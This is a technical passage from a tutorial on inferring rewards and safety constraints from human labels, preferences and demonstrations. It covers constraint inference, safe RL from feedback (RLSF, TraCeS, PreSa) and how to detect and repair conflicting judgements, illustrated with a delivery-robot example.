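When we know the features but not the weight c that each contributes to the safety cost, the constraints are c · μ(C) ≤ b and c · μ(D) > b. These are jointly linear in the weights c and the budget b, so a linear program can still find both once we replace the strict inequality with a minimum gap and fix the scale. No choice of c and b satisfies the constraints if the unsafe policy has the same feature counts as a mixture of safe ones.

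Treating a budget label as a preference can exclude the true reward. Suppose the officer has h = −0.1 and enforces a budget of 0.15. They label D unsafe, but without the budget they would prefer it to A, since D returns 0.78 and A returns 0.6. An analyst who infers h ≤ −1 from the label excludes the officer's true value. We can detect the mistake by asking the officer to compare A and D while ignoring the budget. The officer prefers D, which gives h ≥ −1, and the two constraints together leave at most h = −1.

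The opposite mistake, inferring a budget when the officer has none, can lead an analyst to forbid good policies. Suppose an officer with h = −1.2 and no budget calls D unsafe because it is worse than A and C. An analyst who infers a budget below 0.2 also forbids E, although E returns 0.71 for this officer and C returns 0.68. If the officer later labels E safe, the analyst can detect the mistake, because D and E have the same number of hazard steps and no budget on hazard steps could allow E but forbid D.

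### "Unsafe" as containing an unsafe step

The first two meanings apply to policies. People often label single runs instead, and then "unsafe" usually means that something bad happened during the run. Suppose policy C spends two steps in the hazardous area in one run out of twenty and none in the rest. An officer who watches two runs might label one safe and the other unsafe. If the analyst applies both labels to the policy, C would have to be both within the budget and over it.

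Suppose the unsafe run crossed the yard, a ramp, a corridor and the loading dock, and that a safe run crossed only the yard and the dock. Then the ramp is forbidden, or the corridor is, or both are. We can give each place a variable x that is 1 if the place is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The safe run sets the variables for the yard and the dock to 0, and the unsafe run requires

x(ramp) + x(corridor) ≥ 1.

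This linear inequality expresses the "or" only if the variables are whole numbers. A linear program could set both to 0.5, which does not correspond to any possible rule. An integer program excludes this solution but can take far longer to solve. The alternative is to train a classifier that estimates how likely each step is to be unsafe.

### Cheaper routes as unsafe examples

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) introduced the integer-program approach, which does not require anyone to record an unsafe run. A person demonstrates a safe route that keeps a known quantity, such as length, as low as the unknown constraint allows. As before, any route with a lower value that the robot could physically follow between the same two points must break the constraint.

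The method has three steps:

1. Sample many cheaper routes that respect the robot's dynamics and control limits.
2. Divide the space into cells. Require every cell on a demonstrated route to be safe, and at least one cell on each cheaper route to be unsafe.
3. For each remaining cell, add the assumption that it is safe and ask the solver for a solution. If there is none, the cell is unsafe in every map that fits the data.

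In the example with the ramp and the corridor, the ramp is not guaranteed to be unsafe, because there is a solution in which the ramp is safe and the corridor is forbidden. If a later safe run crosses the ramp, no solution remains in which the corridor is safe, so the corridor is guaranteed to be unsafe.

To narrow down which cell is unsafe, Chou and colleagues also try changing only a short stretch of a demonstration. If the changed route differs from the safe one at a single point, that point must be unsafe.

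They illustrate the gain on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Four demonstrations reduce the roughly 34 million possible maps to 256 if we use only the safe cells, and to 3 if we also use the lower-cost routes. No further task can distinguish these three, because every lower-cost route through one of the two uncertain cells also crosses another cell that could make the route unsafe.

The same difficulty limits what the method can guarantee in general. A route to the middle of a forbidden area usually has to cross its edge first, so an unsafe edge is enough to explain the violation. Chou and colleagues prove that the method can guarantee that states are unsafe only in an outer layer of the area, no thicker than the distance the robot can move in one step. It can also miss parts of this layer. For instance, when the cost is path length, a straight demonstration beside a wall does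 not reveal the wall, because the straight route would be the shortest even if the wall were not there.

The guarantee also depends on the grid. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe points, or the recorded points skip a cell that the robot passed through, the method can label a safe cell as unsafe.

If the demonstration's cost may be up to a fraction δ higher than that of the best safe route, the only routes certain to be unsafe are those with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. For a demonstration of 11 metres and δ = 0.1, these are the routes shorter than 10 metres. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes as certainly unsafe if their cost was at least 10% lower than the demonstration's. They gave the other lower-cost routes a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero as their cost approached the demonstration's. The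 error was larger than in any of their other experiments.

### Failed demonstrations and degrees of badness

A failed attempt shows what to avoid, even if it was not unsafe. In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues extended maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to use failed demonstrations. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the learned policy should have feature counts similar to those of the successful runs. The objective also includes a weighted sum over the features, Σ w_k z_k, which favours policies that differ from the failures. Here z_k is the policy's count of feature k minus the failures' count. The procedure focuses first on the weights for the successes and then on those for the failures. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) notes that the method requires labelled runs and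 a reward that is linear in known features.

Suppose C is the success. If D is the failure, C and D differ only in hazard steps, so the extra term pushes the policy away from hazards. If B is the failure, C also makes 0.1 fewer deliveries, so the term favours fewer deliveries as well. A plain comparison of C with B does not penalise B's extra deliveries. It requires only h ≤ −0.25 when a delivery is worth 1.

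Requiring the policy to resemble the successes limits how much learning from the failures can harm or help. Matching all the successes' feature counts exactly would fix the policy's counts, so the failures can affect them only if the match is approximate or leaves out some features.

*Learning from Failures* (2025), which concerns language models, uses "failure" differently, to mean a pair of answers that a learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

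Some failures are also much worse than others. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) has a person sort runs into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Every run in a better group counts as preferred to every run in a worse one, so three groups of ten runs give 300 comparisons. The method assumes the task reward is known and infers a penalty for each constraint rather than a budget, so it uses the first meaning of "unsafe".

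An ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses only the order of the groups. Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin m from the preferred run's side:

probability of preferring run i to run j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β × (average reward of i − average reward of j) − m))).

The observed preference now has a probability above 1/2 only if the difference in average reward exceeds m/β. A larger m between "good" and "bad" than between "bad" and "very bad" therefore pushes the first two groups further apart. In one test, a simulated agent loses 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one, and the method has to infer both penalties. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it infers constraints of different severity more accurately than earlier methods.

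Part of this information comes from the margins. In a small grid example, the person states that one gap is about twice as large as another, and the analyst adjusts m until the learned rewards reproduce that ratio. As with the minimum gaps between policies, the quality of the result depends on the accuracy of the person's numbers. The model also averages reward over the length of each run, so a single collision lowers the average one-tenth as much in a 100-step run as in a 10-step run.

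### Finding the unsafe step in a long run

An integer program needs a manageable number of cells. For a simulated robot with continuous movements and runs of 1,000 steps, recent methods instead use labels for longer segments to train a neural network that assigns a cost to each step. An early example is RLSF, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024). It repeatedly collects runs, has an evaluator label some of them, fits the cost and improves the policy. The budget is known, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any of its steps was unsafe.

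The estimated probability that a segment is safe is the product of the estimated probabilities that each of its steps is safe. This product becomes tiny in long runs. If each of 1,000 steps has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. Training on the product directly was unstable, so RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. With enough data, the classifier marks a step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

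If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so the classifier marks it correctly. However, the classifier can also mark harmless steps as unsafe. Every run of the delivery robot starts in the yard, so if the analyst labels whole runs and six out of ten are unsafe, the classifier marks the yard as unsafe too. Because the classifier errs only in this direction, the learned cost is never too low. A policy that keeps within the budget under the learned cost therefore also does so under the true cost, but it may be more cautious than necessary.

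Chirra and colleagues used a script to simulate the evaluator. On seven tasks it labelled whole runs of 500 or 1,000 steps, and the average number of labelled runs ranged from 647 to 4,170 depending on the task. On most of these tasks, fewer than 1% of the trained policy's steps were unsafe, though on one it was 1.9%. Tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, because an agent touches an obstacle only briefly and a label for the whole run does not show when. On one of these tasks, the script labelled nearly eight million steps, from 7,892 runs of 1,000. It also labelled single steps in the driving tasks, because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have had the same label.

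*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) needs neither the cost function nor the budget. It assumes that a violation cannot be undone, as with a crash or a used-up allowance. A network processes the run step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far estimates the probability that no violation has occurred yet. Low and colleagues fit this product directly to the labels and put a lower limit on each factor to keep training stable.

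The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so multiplying factors corresponds to adding costs. For example, factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98 give costs of about 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, and the middle step accounts for most of the total. If at least 90% of runs should be acceptable, the average total cost per run must be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit is stricter than necessary. Suppose the network gives 19 runs out of 20 a probability of 1 of being acceptable and the last one a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.95, which meets the 90% target, but the average cost is 0.23, which exceeds the limit.

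Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF on tasks that allow an average of 25 unsafe steps per run. The table shows their main results for four of the eight tasks, averaged over eight training runs.

| Task | Unsafe steps, RLSF | Unsafe steps, TraCeS | Reward, RLSF | Reward, TraCeS | Labelled runs, RLSF | Labelled runs, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 1.6 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
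| CarCircle1 | 33.8 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 22.4 | 2,469 | 2,373 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Walker2d | 0.3 | 24.1 | 2,798 | 2,211 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

On average, TraCeS stayed within the limit on all eight tasks and RLSF on seven. A standard algorithm given the true cost and budget exceeded the limit on three tasks. A simpler network that learned a cost and a budget separately exceeded it on five, including one where it took 284 unsafe steps per run.

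The comparison with RLSF depends partly on what the labels mean. Low and colleagues used the same labelling rule for both methods, which makes a run unacceptable only when its total cost reaches the limit. But RLSF was built for labels that make a run unacceptable if it contains at least one unsafe step. Under Low and colleagues' rule, unsafe steps also occur in acceptable runs, so RLSF loses its guarantee that the learned cost is never too low.

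The numbers of labelled runs also understate the labelling work. In these tasks, each labelled run had a label every 20 steps showing whether a violation had occurred by then. A 500-step run has 25 labels, so 5,830 such runs have about 146,000. Since violations cannot be undone, these labels locate the first violation to within 20 steps, which makes them much easier to learn from than a single label for the whole run. Both methods also started with a network trained on existing data, which the table does not include.

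The only human labels came from a small study in which a person marked whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 of these labels per training run, the robot fell in a smaller share of runs with TraCeS than with RLSF or the simpler network.

Low and colleagues describe the step costs in TraCeS as a signal for training a policy, not as a recovery of the hidden cost function. If a rule allows 25 unsafe steps, for example, the learned cost peaks around the step that uses up the allowance because the label changes there, even though that step is no more dangerous than the unsafe steps before it. The network can also assign some of the cost to a harmless step that occurs mainly in rejected runs, such as a robot switching on a warning light just before it enters the hazardous area.

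### Preferences and safety labels together

A person can also judge task performance and safety separately on the same runs. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) presents PreSa, in which a person says which of two recorded segments does the task better, ignoring safety, and labels each segment as safe or unsafe. PreSa then trains a policy directly from these judgements, without estimating a reward or a cost.

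PreSa starts with a reference policy that imitates all the recordings. A segment's score is high if the new policy is more likely than the reference policy to take the actions in it. PreSa converts this score, relative to the average segment's, into a probability that the segment is safe. It then looks for the policy that best fits the preferences while giving the correct safety labels an average probability of at least δ. The safety labels therefore restrict the policy, as a budget does, but don't give us a set of admissible rewards to reuse in another environment.

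The main tests used 10,000 pairs with simulated answers. PreSa kept the cost within the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks with detailed results. A version of Safe RLHF, which learns a reward and a cost before training a policy, did so on 5, including one exactly at the limit. PreSa's average reward was lower in all three groups of tasks, so part of its safety came from doing less. In a drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

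With human feedback on two driving tasks, 87% and 83% of PreSa's test runs were safe, compared with 70% and 55% for Safe RLHF. A policy trained on overall preferences, in which people weighed the task and safety together, reached 80% and 73%. These results support asking people about the task and safety separately. However, the evaluation used only ten test runs from each of three training runs, so the difference between 87% and 80% is about two test runs out of 30.

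When Gong and colleagues merged the two answers into one label, marking a segment as good only if it was both safe and preferred, the policies earned almost no reward. A preferred segment may be only slightly better than a poor alternative, so many of the "good" segments were poor too. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) also sorts runs into desirable and undesirable, but reports good results. Its desirable runs are safe and have a high reward, and its data include actual rewards, so the method does not have to infer quality from a single comparison.

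PreSa comes with a proof that its safety score on the recorded segments is close to its score on new segments from the same source, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Gong and colleagues interpret this as assurance that the policy will remain safe in use. But a trained policy can reach situations that the recordings do not contain, and the proof does not cover those.

### Getting unsafe examples without causing harm

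Unsafe runs are both important and scarce because they can cause harm. Policy D enters the hazardous area in one run out of ten, so collecting 20 hazardous runs takes about 200 runs. For a policy that enters it once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 20,000. In both cases, the robot has to enter the hazardous area 20 times.

RLSF and TraCeS use labelled runs of the policy being trained, so the agent commits violations while it learns. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real robot it would cause the accidents the method is supposed to prevent.

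Chirra and colleagues also point out that if the learned cost of a place is too low, the agent goes there and violates the constraint, and the evaluator's label then corrects the error. If the cost is too high, the agent stays away, so nobody labels the place as safe. When RLSF kept only the labels from about the last two rounds of data collection, its policies became too cautious. Keeping the older labels reduces this problem.

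PreSa learns entirely from existing recordings, which avoids new accidents. But recordings of normal operation contain few unsafe segments, so a classifier trained on them could label every segment safe and still be right most of the time. PreSa therefore weights the two groups. In one set of tasks, the unsafe segments together counted ten times as much as the safe ones, and in another they counted half as much, so the balance has to be tuned for each problem.

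Easier ways to obtain unsafe examples, such as Chou and colleagues' method, generate them only on a computer, but they require a known task cost and a near-optimal demonstrator.

Chirra and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a supervisor steps in before harm occurs, either ending the run when the agent is about to do something unsafe or taking control and steering it back to a safe state. Unlike a label for the whole run, an intervention shows roughly when the danger arose. But it reflects what the supervisor expected to happen. If a nervous supervisor stops the robot ten steps before the ramp on every run, the approach to the ramp will look forbidden in the data, and no run will continue far enough to correct the mistake.

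## Checking that the constraints can hold together

Suppose the person who ranked A above B and C above A also ranks B above C. The three rankings form a cycle, so no reward can strictly satisfy them all. A would have to return more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Most conflicts involve many inequalities and are harder to spot, but a linear program can detect them all.

### One margin for all the inequalities

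For each comparison i, let x_i be the preferred policy's feature counts minus the other policy's. The test finds weights w and a margin t that

maximise t, subject to w · x_i ≥ t for every i, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every weight w_j.

If the largest t is positive, the solution w is a reward that satisfies every comparison strictly. The zero reward always gives t = 0, so if the largest t is zero, no reward satisfies every comparison strictly. Without the limits on the weights, we could make t as large as we like by scaling up any reward that satisfies them all strictly.

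If we instead set the delivery weight to 1, as before, we rule out the zero reward, and t can be negative. The table adds judgements one at a time. "A over D" is the safety officer's "unsafe" label on D, written as a preference.

| Judgements | Largest t | Value of h |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, C over A | 0.117 | −0.83 |
| The same, plus A over D | 0.067 | −1.33 |
| The same, plus B over C | −0.1 | −0.5 |

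The last row means that every value of h violates at least one of the four judgements by 0.1 or more.

When no reward fits, linear-programming duality provides a proof in the form of non-negative weights on the comparisons, not all zero, that make the weighted differences in counts add up to zero. In the cycle, the three weights are equal. Each policy appears once on the preferred side and once on the other, so the differences cancel for any choice of features, and adding features cannot make a reward fit a cycle.

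Setting the delivery weight to 1 also creates conflicts that are not cycles. "A over B" and "B over C" form a consistent ranking, but they require h ≤ −0.6 and h ≥ −0.25, which can't both hold. A robot that follows A in four of five runs and B in the other averages 0.66 deliveries and 0.1 hazard steps. C has the same number of hazard steps and 0.8 deliveries, so anyone who likes deliveries and cares only about the two features must rank C above A or above B. Adding a feature could remove this conflict.

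### From a task to a reward

Abel and colleagues use this kind of test to decide whether a task has a reward at all. They consider three ways to state a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of runs of a fixed length.

Calling a set of policies acceptable can mean that they are all optimal, and therefore tie, or only that each one beats every unacceptable policy. Suppose C and D are acceptable and A and B are not. Any h between −1 and −0.33 meets the looser requirement. No h meets the stricter one, because C and D tie only when h is zero, and B is then the best policy.

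Comparing the acceptable policies with all the others would usually take too long. The algorithm compares them only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state:

1. Compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy and every neighbour.
2. Require each acceptable policy to return at least ε more than each neighbour. In the strict version, also require the acceptable policies to tie.
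3. Maximise ε. If it is positive, return the reward, and otherwise report that none exists.

The neighbours are enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. Suppose every neighbour returns less than every acceptable policy. If we start from an acceptable policy, the path to an optimal one cannot leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside would be a neighbour that returns at least as much as an acceptable policy. So some optimal policy is acceptable. If we start from an unacceptable policy, the path to that optimum must enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it does is a neighbour. The starting policy returns no more than this neighbour, so it also returns less than every acceptable policy.

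For the robot that passes ten junctions with two choices at each, an acceptable policy has at most ten neighbours. The proof by Abel and colleagues leaves the number of states out of this count, but the corrected count still grows only polynomially. They prove that all three kinds of task can be solved in polynomial time. The running time grows with the number of policies or runs in the task, so a very long list still takes a long time to process.

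The result requires rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for orderings of policies if rewards can take only finitely many values, so no polynomial-time method is known. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in comparisons, with every reward equal to 0 or 1. Each true-or-false variable gets two end states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action that leads to either state with equal probability must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1. A condition such as "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to the three corresponding states with equal probability and must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0. Any rewards that satisfy the comparisons give a solution to the puzzle.

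### Each action in exactly one state

The earlier task requires using each action in exactly one of two states. Let π₁₂ be the policy that takes a₁ in state s₁ and a₂ in state s₂. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, and the unacceptable ones are π₁₁ and π₂₂.

Suppose first that actions do not affect which state comes next. Every policy then makes the same expected discounted number of visits to each state, n₁ and n₂, and

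return of π₁₂ + return of π₂₁
= n₁r(s₁, a₁) + n₂r(s₂, a₂) + n₁r(s₁, a₂) + n₂r(s₂, a₁)
= return of π₁₁ + return of π₂₂.

The two acceptable policies have the same total return as the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable policies must be optimal too, since neither can return more than an optimal policy. The looser version of the task also fails, because two policies cannot both return more than the other two when the totals are equal.

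Abel and colleagues state that no choice of transitions or discount factor makes the task expressible. We can prove this for the strict version using g(s, a) from the section on demonstrations. It is zero for every action an optimal policy takes in a state it visits. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal and both visit both states, g is zero for all four state-action pairs, so every policy is optimal, including the unacceptable ones. If either policy never reaches one of the states, changing its action there gives an unacceptable policy with the same visits and therefore the same return.

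*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an exact condition for the looser version. A reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. In the two-state task with fixed transitions, the even mixtures of the two groups have the same occupancy measure, so no reward can separate the groups.

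Limits on behaviour can express more than a reward can. Miura proves that several limits together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visits as an unacceptable one. At γ = 0.9, a run has ten discounted steps. In Miura's version of the two-state task, requiring between two and eight of them to use a₂ is enough, because this excludes π₁₁, which never uses a₂, and π₂₂, which always does. So if the comparisons conflict, the person may be enforcing a limit that no reward can replace.

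### How often tasks have no reward

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on the random sets of acceptable policies mentioned earlier. They started with environments with four states and three actions at γ = 0.95 and varied one characteristic at a time, such as the number of states, the randomness of the transitions or the number of acceptable policies.

The share of sets that had a reward was clearly higher for the looser version than for the strict one. The share fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike, which makes sense because dissimilar policies can be recombined into more policies that must also be optimal. But people do not choose acceptable policies at random, so these shares do not measure how often a real request has no reward.

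A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In the example by Abel and colleagues, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and should take a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2. In one environment, a₁ keeps the agent in its current state and a₂ switches states, so the desired policy reaches state 1 and stays there, and state 1 needs the higher reward. In the other environment, the effects of the actions are swapped, so the desired policy stays in state 2 instead, and state 2 needs the higher reward.

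This example assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for each desired action works in both environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an instruction for which rewarding actions is not enough: always remain able to return to the start. In any one environment, a reward can penalise the states from which the agent cannot return. These states differ between environments, so no single reward works in all of them.

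We can check several environments at once by putting all their inequalities into one linear program. If the judgements from each environment are consistent on their own but inconsistent when combined, the features probably omit something that matters to the judge and differs between environments.

### Finding the cause of a conflict

The test does not show which judgement is wrong, or whether any of them is. We can start by finding a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but become compatible if we remove any one of them. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can find one automatically. There may be many, and the solver is not guaranteed to find the smallest. With a delivery worth 1, the four judgements in the robot example contain two minimal conflicts: "A over B" with "B over C", and "A over D" with "B over C". "B over C" is in both, so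 we should check it first.

The easiest check is to ask the person again. If the first answer was a slip, the second will usually differ. Slips are most likely when the policies being compared have similar returns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for cleaning preference data for language models, reports that cycles typically occur in clusters of comparisons over similar prompts and responses.

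An answer may also change because the person has no settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to very similar material in two datasets of human ratings. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator gave an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request to sabotage a reactor's safety systems at 100 and that of a reworded version at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options. If an answer changes with the wording, the inequality derived from it partly reflects how the question was asked.

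These inconsistencies don't average out. In the harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. It is still unknown whether this filtering leads to a better reward. Repeating questions also doesn't detect a judge who always takes "better" to mean something other than what the analyst intended.

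If several people gave the answers, we should test each person's answers separately. Suppose three people answer one question each. The first has h = −0.1 and prefers B to C, the second has h = −1 and prefers C to A, and the third has h = −3 and prefers A to B. All three are right about their own rewards, but together their answers form the cycle. If all three had answered all three questions, the majority would have ranked C first, A second and B third, with no cycle. But majorities can form cycles in other cases, even when every individual is consistent.

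A missing feature can make one person's stable answers conflict. In the earlier example of policy C's noise at night, leaving out noise turned "A over C" into h ≤ −2, but the same person also prefers B to C, which requires h ≥ −0.25. With a noise feature, both answers fit. Rerunning the test with a separate reward for every state-action pair is a useful check. If the conflict disappears, the features may be the cause, although so many unknowns can also fit some mistaken answers.

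Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these two sources of error for answers pooled from many people. Part of a reward's error arises because its features treat different options as the same. The rest arises because no reward could fit the pooled answers, even with perfect features. For example, suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 would need a reward difference of ln 2 at each step, or 3 ln 2 in total, but the differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

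Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because options that used to look identical now give comparisons that may conflict. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Adding a feature cannot worsen the best possible fit, because the reward need not use it, so the higher total with many features probably comes from how the rewards were fitted.

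A preference that depends on history shows up when a person ranks two runs with identical counts. Suppose the person minds hazard steps only while the robot is carrying a parcel. In one run, the robot takes two hazard steps and then delivers the parcel. In the other, it delivers the parcel first and then takes two hazard steps. Without discounting, the difference in counts is zero, so no weights can give a positive margin. If the runs also contain the same state-action pairs equally often, no feature of state and action can distinguish them. The state itself has to record whether the robot is carrying a parcel. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that reward machines do this more generally by keeping just enough memory of the run for an ordinary reward to work. Adding this memory makes the set of states larger.

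Some consistent preferences cannot be represented by any reward, even with perfect features and memory. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside a few trivial cases, no reward reproduces the ordering of someone who wants a safety threshold met first and then as much performance as possible. Suppose a person allows up to 0.2 hazard steps and otherwise cares only about deliveries. Their strict preferences among A, B, C and D are all compatible with h = −0.8, so the test detects no conflict. Adding a policy F with 0.95 deliveries and 0.21 hazard steps reveals one, because the person ranks A above F, which requires h ≤ −1.67, and D above A, which requires h ≥ −1. The conflict appears only when the comparisons include a policy just over the threshold.

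A wrong suboptimality bound can also make the constraints conflict. We can look for one by raising one bound at a time, but the smallest change that makes the constraints compatible may not make them correct. In the earlier example, the cautious operator's declared bound of 0.05 conflicted with the reckless operator's bound of 0.4. Raising the cautious bound to 0.075 or the reckless one to 0.5 removes the conflict. The first change is smaller and is made to the bound that was wrong, but it leaves h = −1.25 as the only allowed value, which excludes the true value of −1.

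### Repairing a conflict

If we can't find the cause or ask again, we have to relax the constraints. One way is to give each judgement its own slack s_i ≥ 0, so that the inequality becomes w · x_i + s_i ≥ 0, and then minimise the total slack. The four judgements need the following amounts of slack.

| Judgement | Slack needed | At h = −0.25 | At h = −0.6 | At h = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | max(0, 0.3 + 0.5h) | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
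| C over A | max(0, −0.2 − 0.1h) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | max(0, −0.1 − 0.4h) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| A over D | max(0, 0.2 + 0.2h) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.325 | 0.22 | 0.3 |

The smallest total is 0.22, at h = −0.6. Lowering h by 0.1 would reduce the "A over D" term by 0.02 but increase the "B over C" term by 0.04. Raising h by 0.1 would reduce the "B over C" term by 0.04 but increase the "A over B" term by 0.05 and the "A over D" term by 0.02.

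Other repairs give different answers for the same four judgements.

| Repair | Result | Judgements contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest equal allowance for every judgement | h = −0.5 | A over B by 0.05, B over C by 0.1, A over D by 0.1 |
| Least total slack | h = −0.6 | B over C by 0.14, A over D by 0.08 |
| Fewest judgements dropped | −2 ≤ h ≤ −1 | B over C by 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Bradley-Terry model with β = 10 | h ≈ −0.65 | B over C by 0.16, A over D by 0.07 |

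The 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues uses an equal allowance, ε_r, and suggests starting with a large value and reducing it until the feasible set becomes trivial or empty. This limits the worst violation but can spread violations across many judgements, and here it contradicts three out of four. The paper also bounds how often a reward in the set will violate a new comparison by more than ε_r. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound is about 4% at 95% confidence. The bound can hold only for a reward fixed in advance, because if there are a million options, 1,000 comparisons involve at most 2,000 of them, and a reward in the set can rank all the others backwards.

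Minimising total slack contradicts fewer judgements, but the result depends on how large the differences in counts are. An inequality with large differences can need a lot of slack even if the person was barely sure of the answer. The result can also look more certain than it is. The minimum leaves a single value of h, whereas allowing a total slack of 0.25 gives −0.75 ≤ h ≤ −0.5. If the answers came from the three people with h = −0.1, −1 and −3, none of their rewards is in that interval.

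Dropping "B over C" makes the other three judgements compatible and leaves an interval. This is the best repair if that answer was a mistake. But if the true h is −0.2, "B over C" is correct and the two answers that conflict with it are wrong. Dropping constraints also hides minority views, because the answers that conflict with the most others are dropped first.

Finding the fewest judgements to drop is NP-hard, which makes it difficult in larger problems. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains that we must delete at least one inequality from every minimal conflict, and that the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) therefore describes heuristics that remove constraints one by one, without guaranteeing that they remove the fewest.

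A probabilistic model needs no repair when answers conflict, because it gives every answer a nonzero probability. But the conflict is easy to miss, because the model returns a reward whether or not the answers are consistent. With β = 10, the model gives "B over C" a probability of only 17%, but the analyst has to check the individual answers to see this.

Fitting β as well can reveal the problem. Before the person added "B over C", a large β made the other three answers almost certain. No combination of h and β gives all four answers a joint probability above about 6.5%, barely more than the 6.25% from tossing a coin for each. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β as a sign of a missing feature. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to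 the table, but the robot's features do not include the distance to the table. No reward explains the pushes well, so the estimated β is low.

However, a cycle or a careless judge also lowers β. Bobu and colleagues also note that a missing feature can look like slight noise, especially if the robot considers many possible rewards. Each answer may then fit some reward, and it becomes clear only after many more answers that no single reward fits them all.

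## Choosing what evidence to collect, and what no evidence can settle

Mutually consistent constraints usually still leave many admissible rewards. Asking more questions takes people's time, and some questions cannot rule out any of these rewards, whatever the answer.

### When a new inequality changes nothing

Suppose we know that A is better than B, so h ≤ −0.6. If the person then says that C is better than B, we get h ≤ −0.25, which every remaining value already satisfies. The new inequality is redundant. A linear program can check this for any inequality w · x ≥ 0:

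minimise w · x, subject to all the constraints collected so far.

If the minimum is negative, some admissible reward violates the new inequality, so adding the inequality shrinks the feasible set. Otherwise, adding it changes nothing. Here the minimum of −0.1 − 0.4h is 0.14, at h = −0.6, so the feasible set stays the same.

Whether "C over B" is redundant depends on the other constraints in the program. If deliveries could have a negative weight, then weights of −1 on deliveries and 0.5 on hazard steps would satisfy "A over B" but not "C over B". If we also know that C is better than A, "C over B" is redundant whatever the sign of the delivery weight.

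We can run the test before asking for a comparison. If w · x is negative for some admissible rewards and positive for others, either answer will shrink the set. The answers "A over B" and "C over A" restrict h to between −2 and −0.6. Of the ten pairs among policies A to E, only three can narrow that range further: A and E, whose returns cross at h = −1.75; C and E, at −1.5; and A and D, at −1.

Which of these questions is best depends on how we measure the size of the feasible set. Asking about C and E leaves an interval of length 0.5 or 0.9, and asking about A and D leaves one of length 0.4 or 1, so asking about C and E looks better in the worst case. But if we measure the set by its angle in the plane of the two weights, asking about A and D looks better. The set is then a wedge of about 32 degrees, which A and D split into 18 and 14 degrees, and C and E split into 7 and 25.

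### Teaching with few demonstrations

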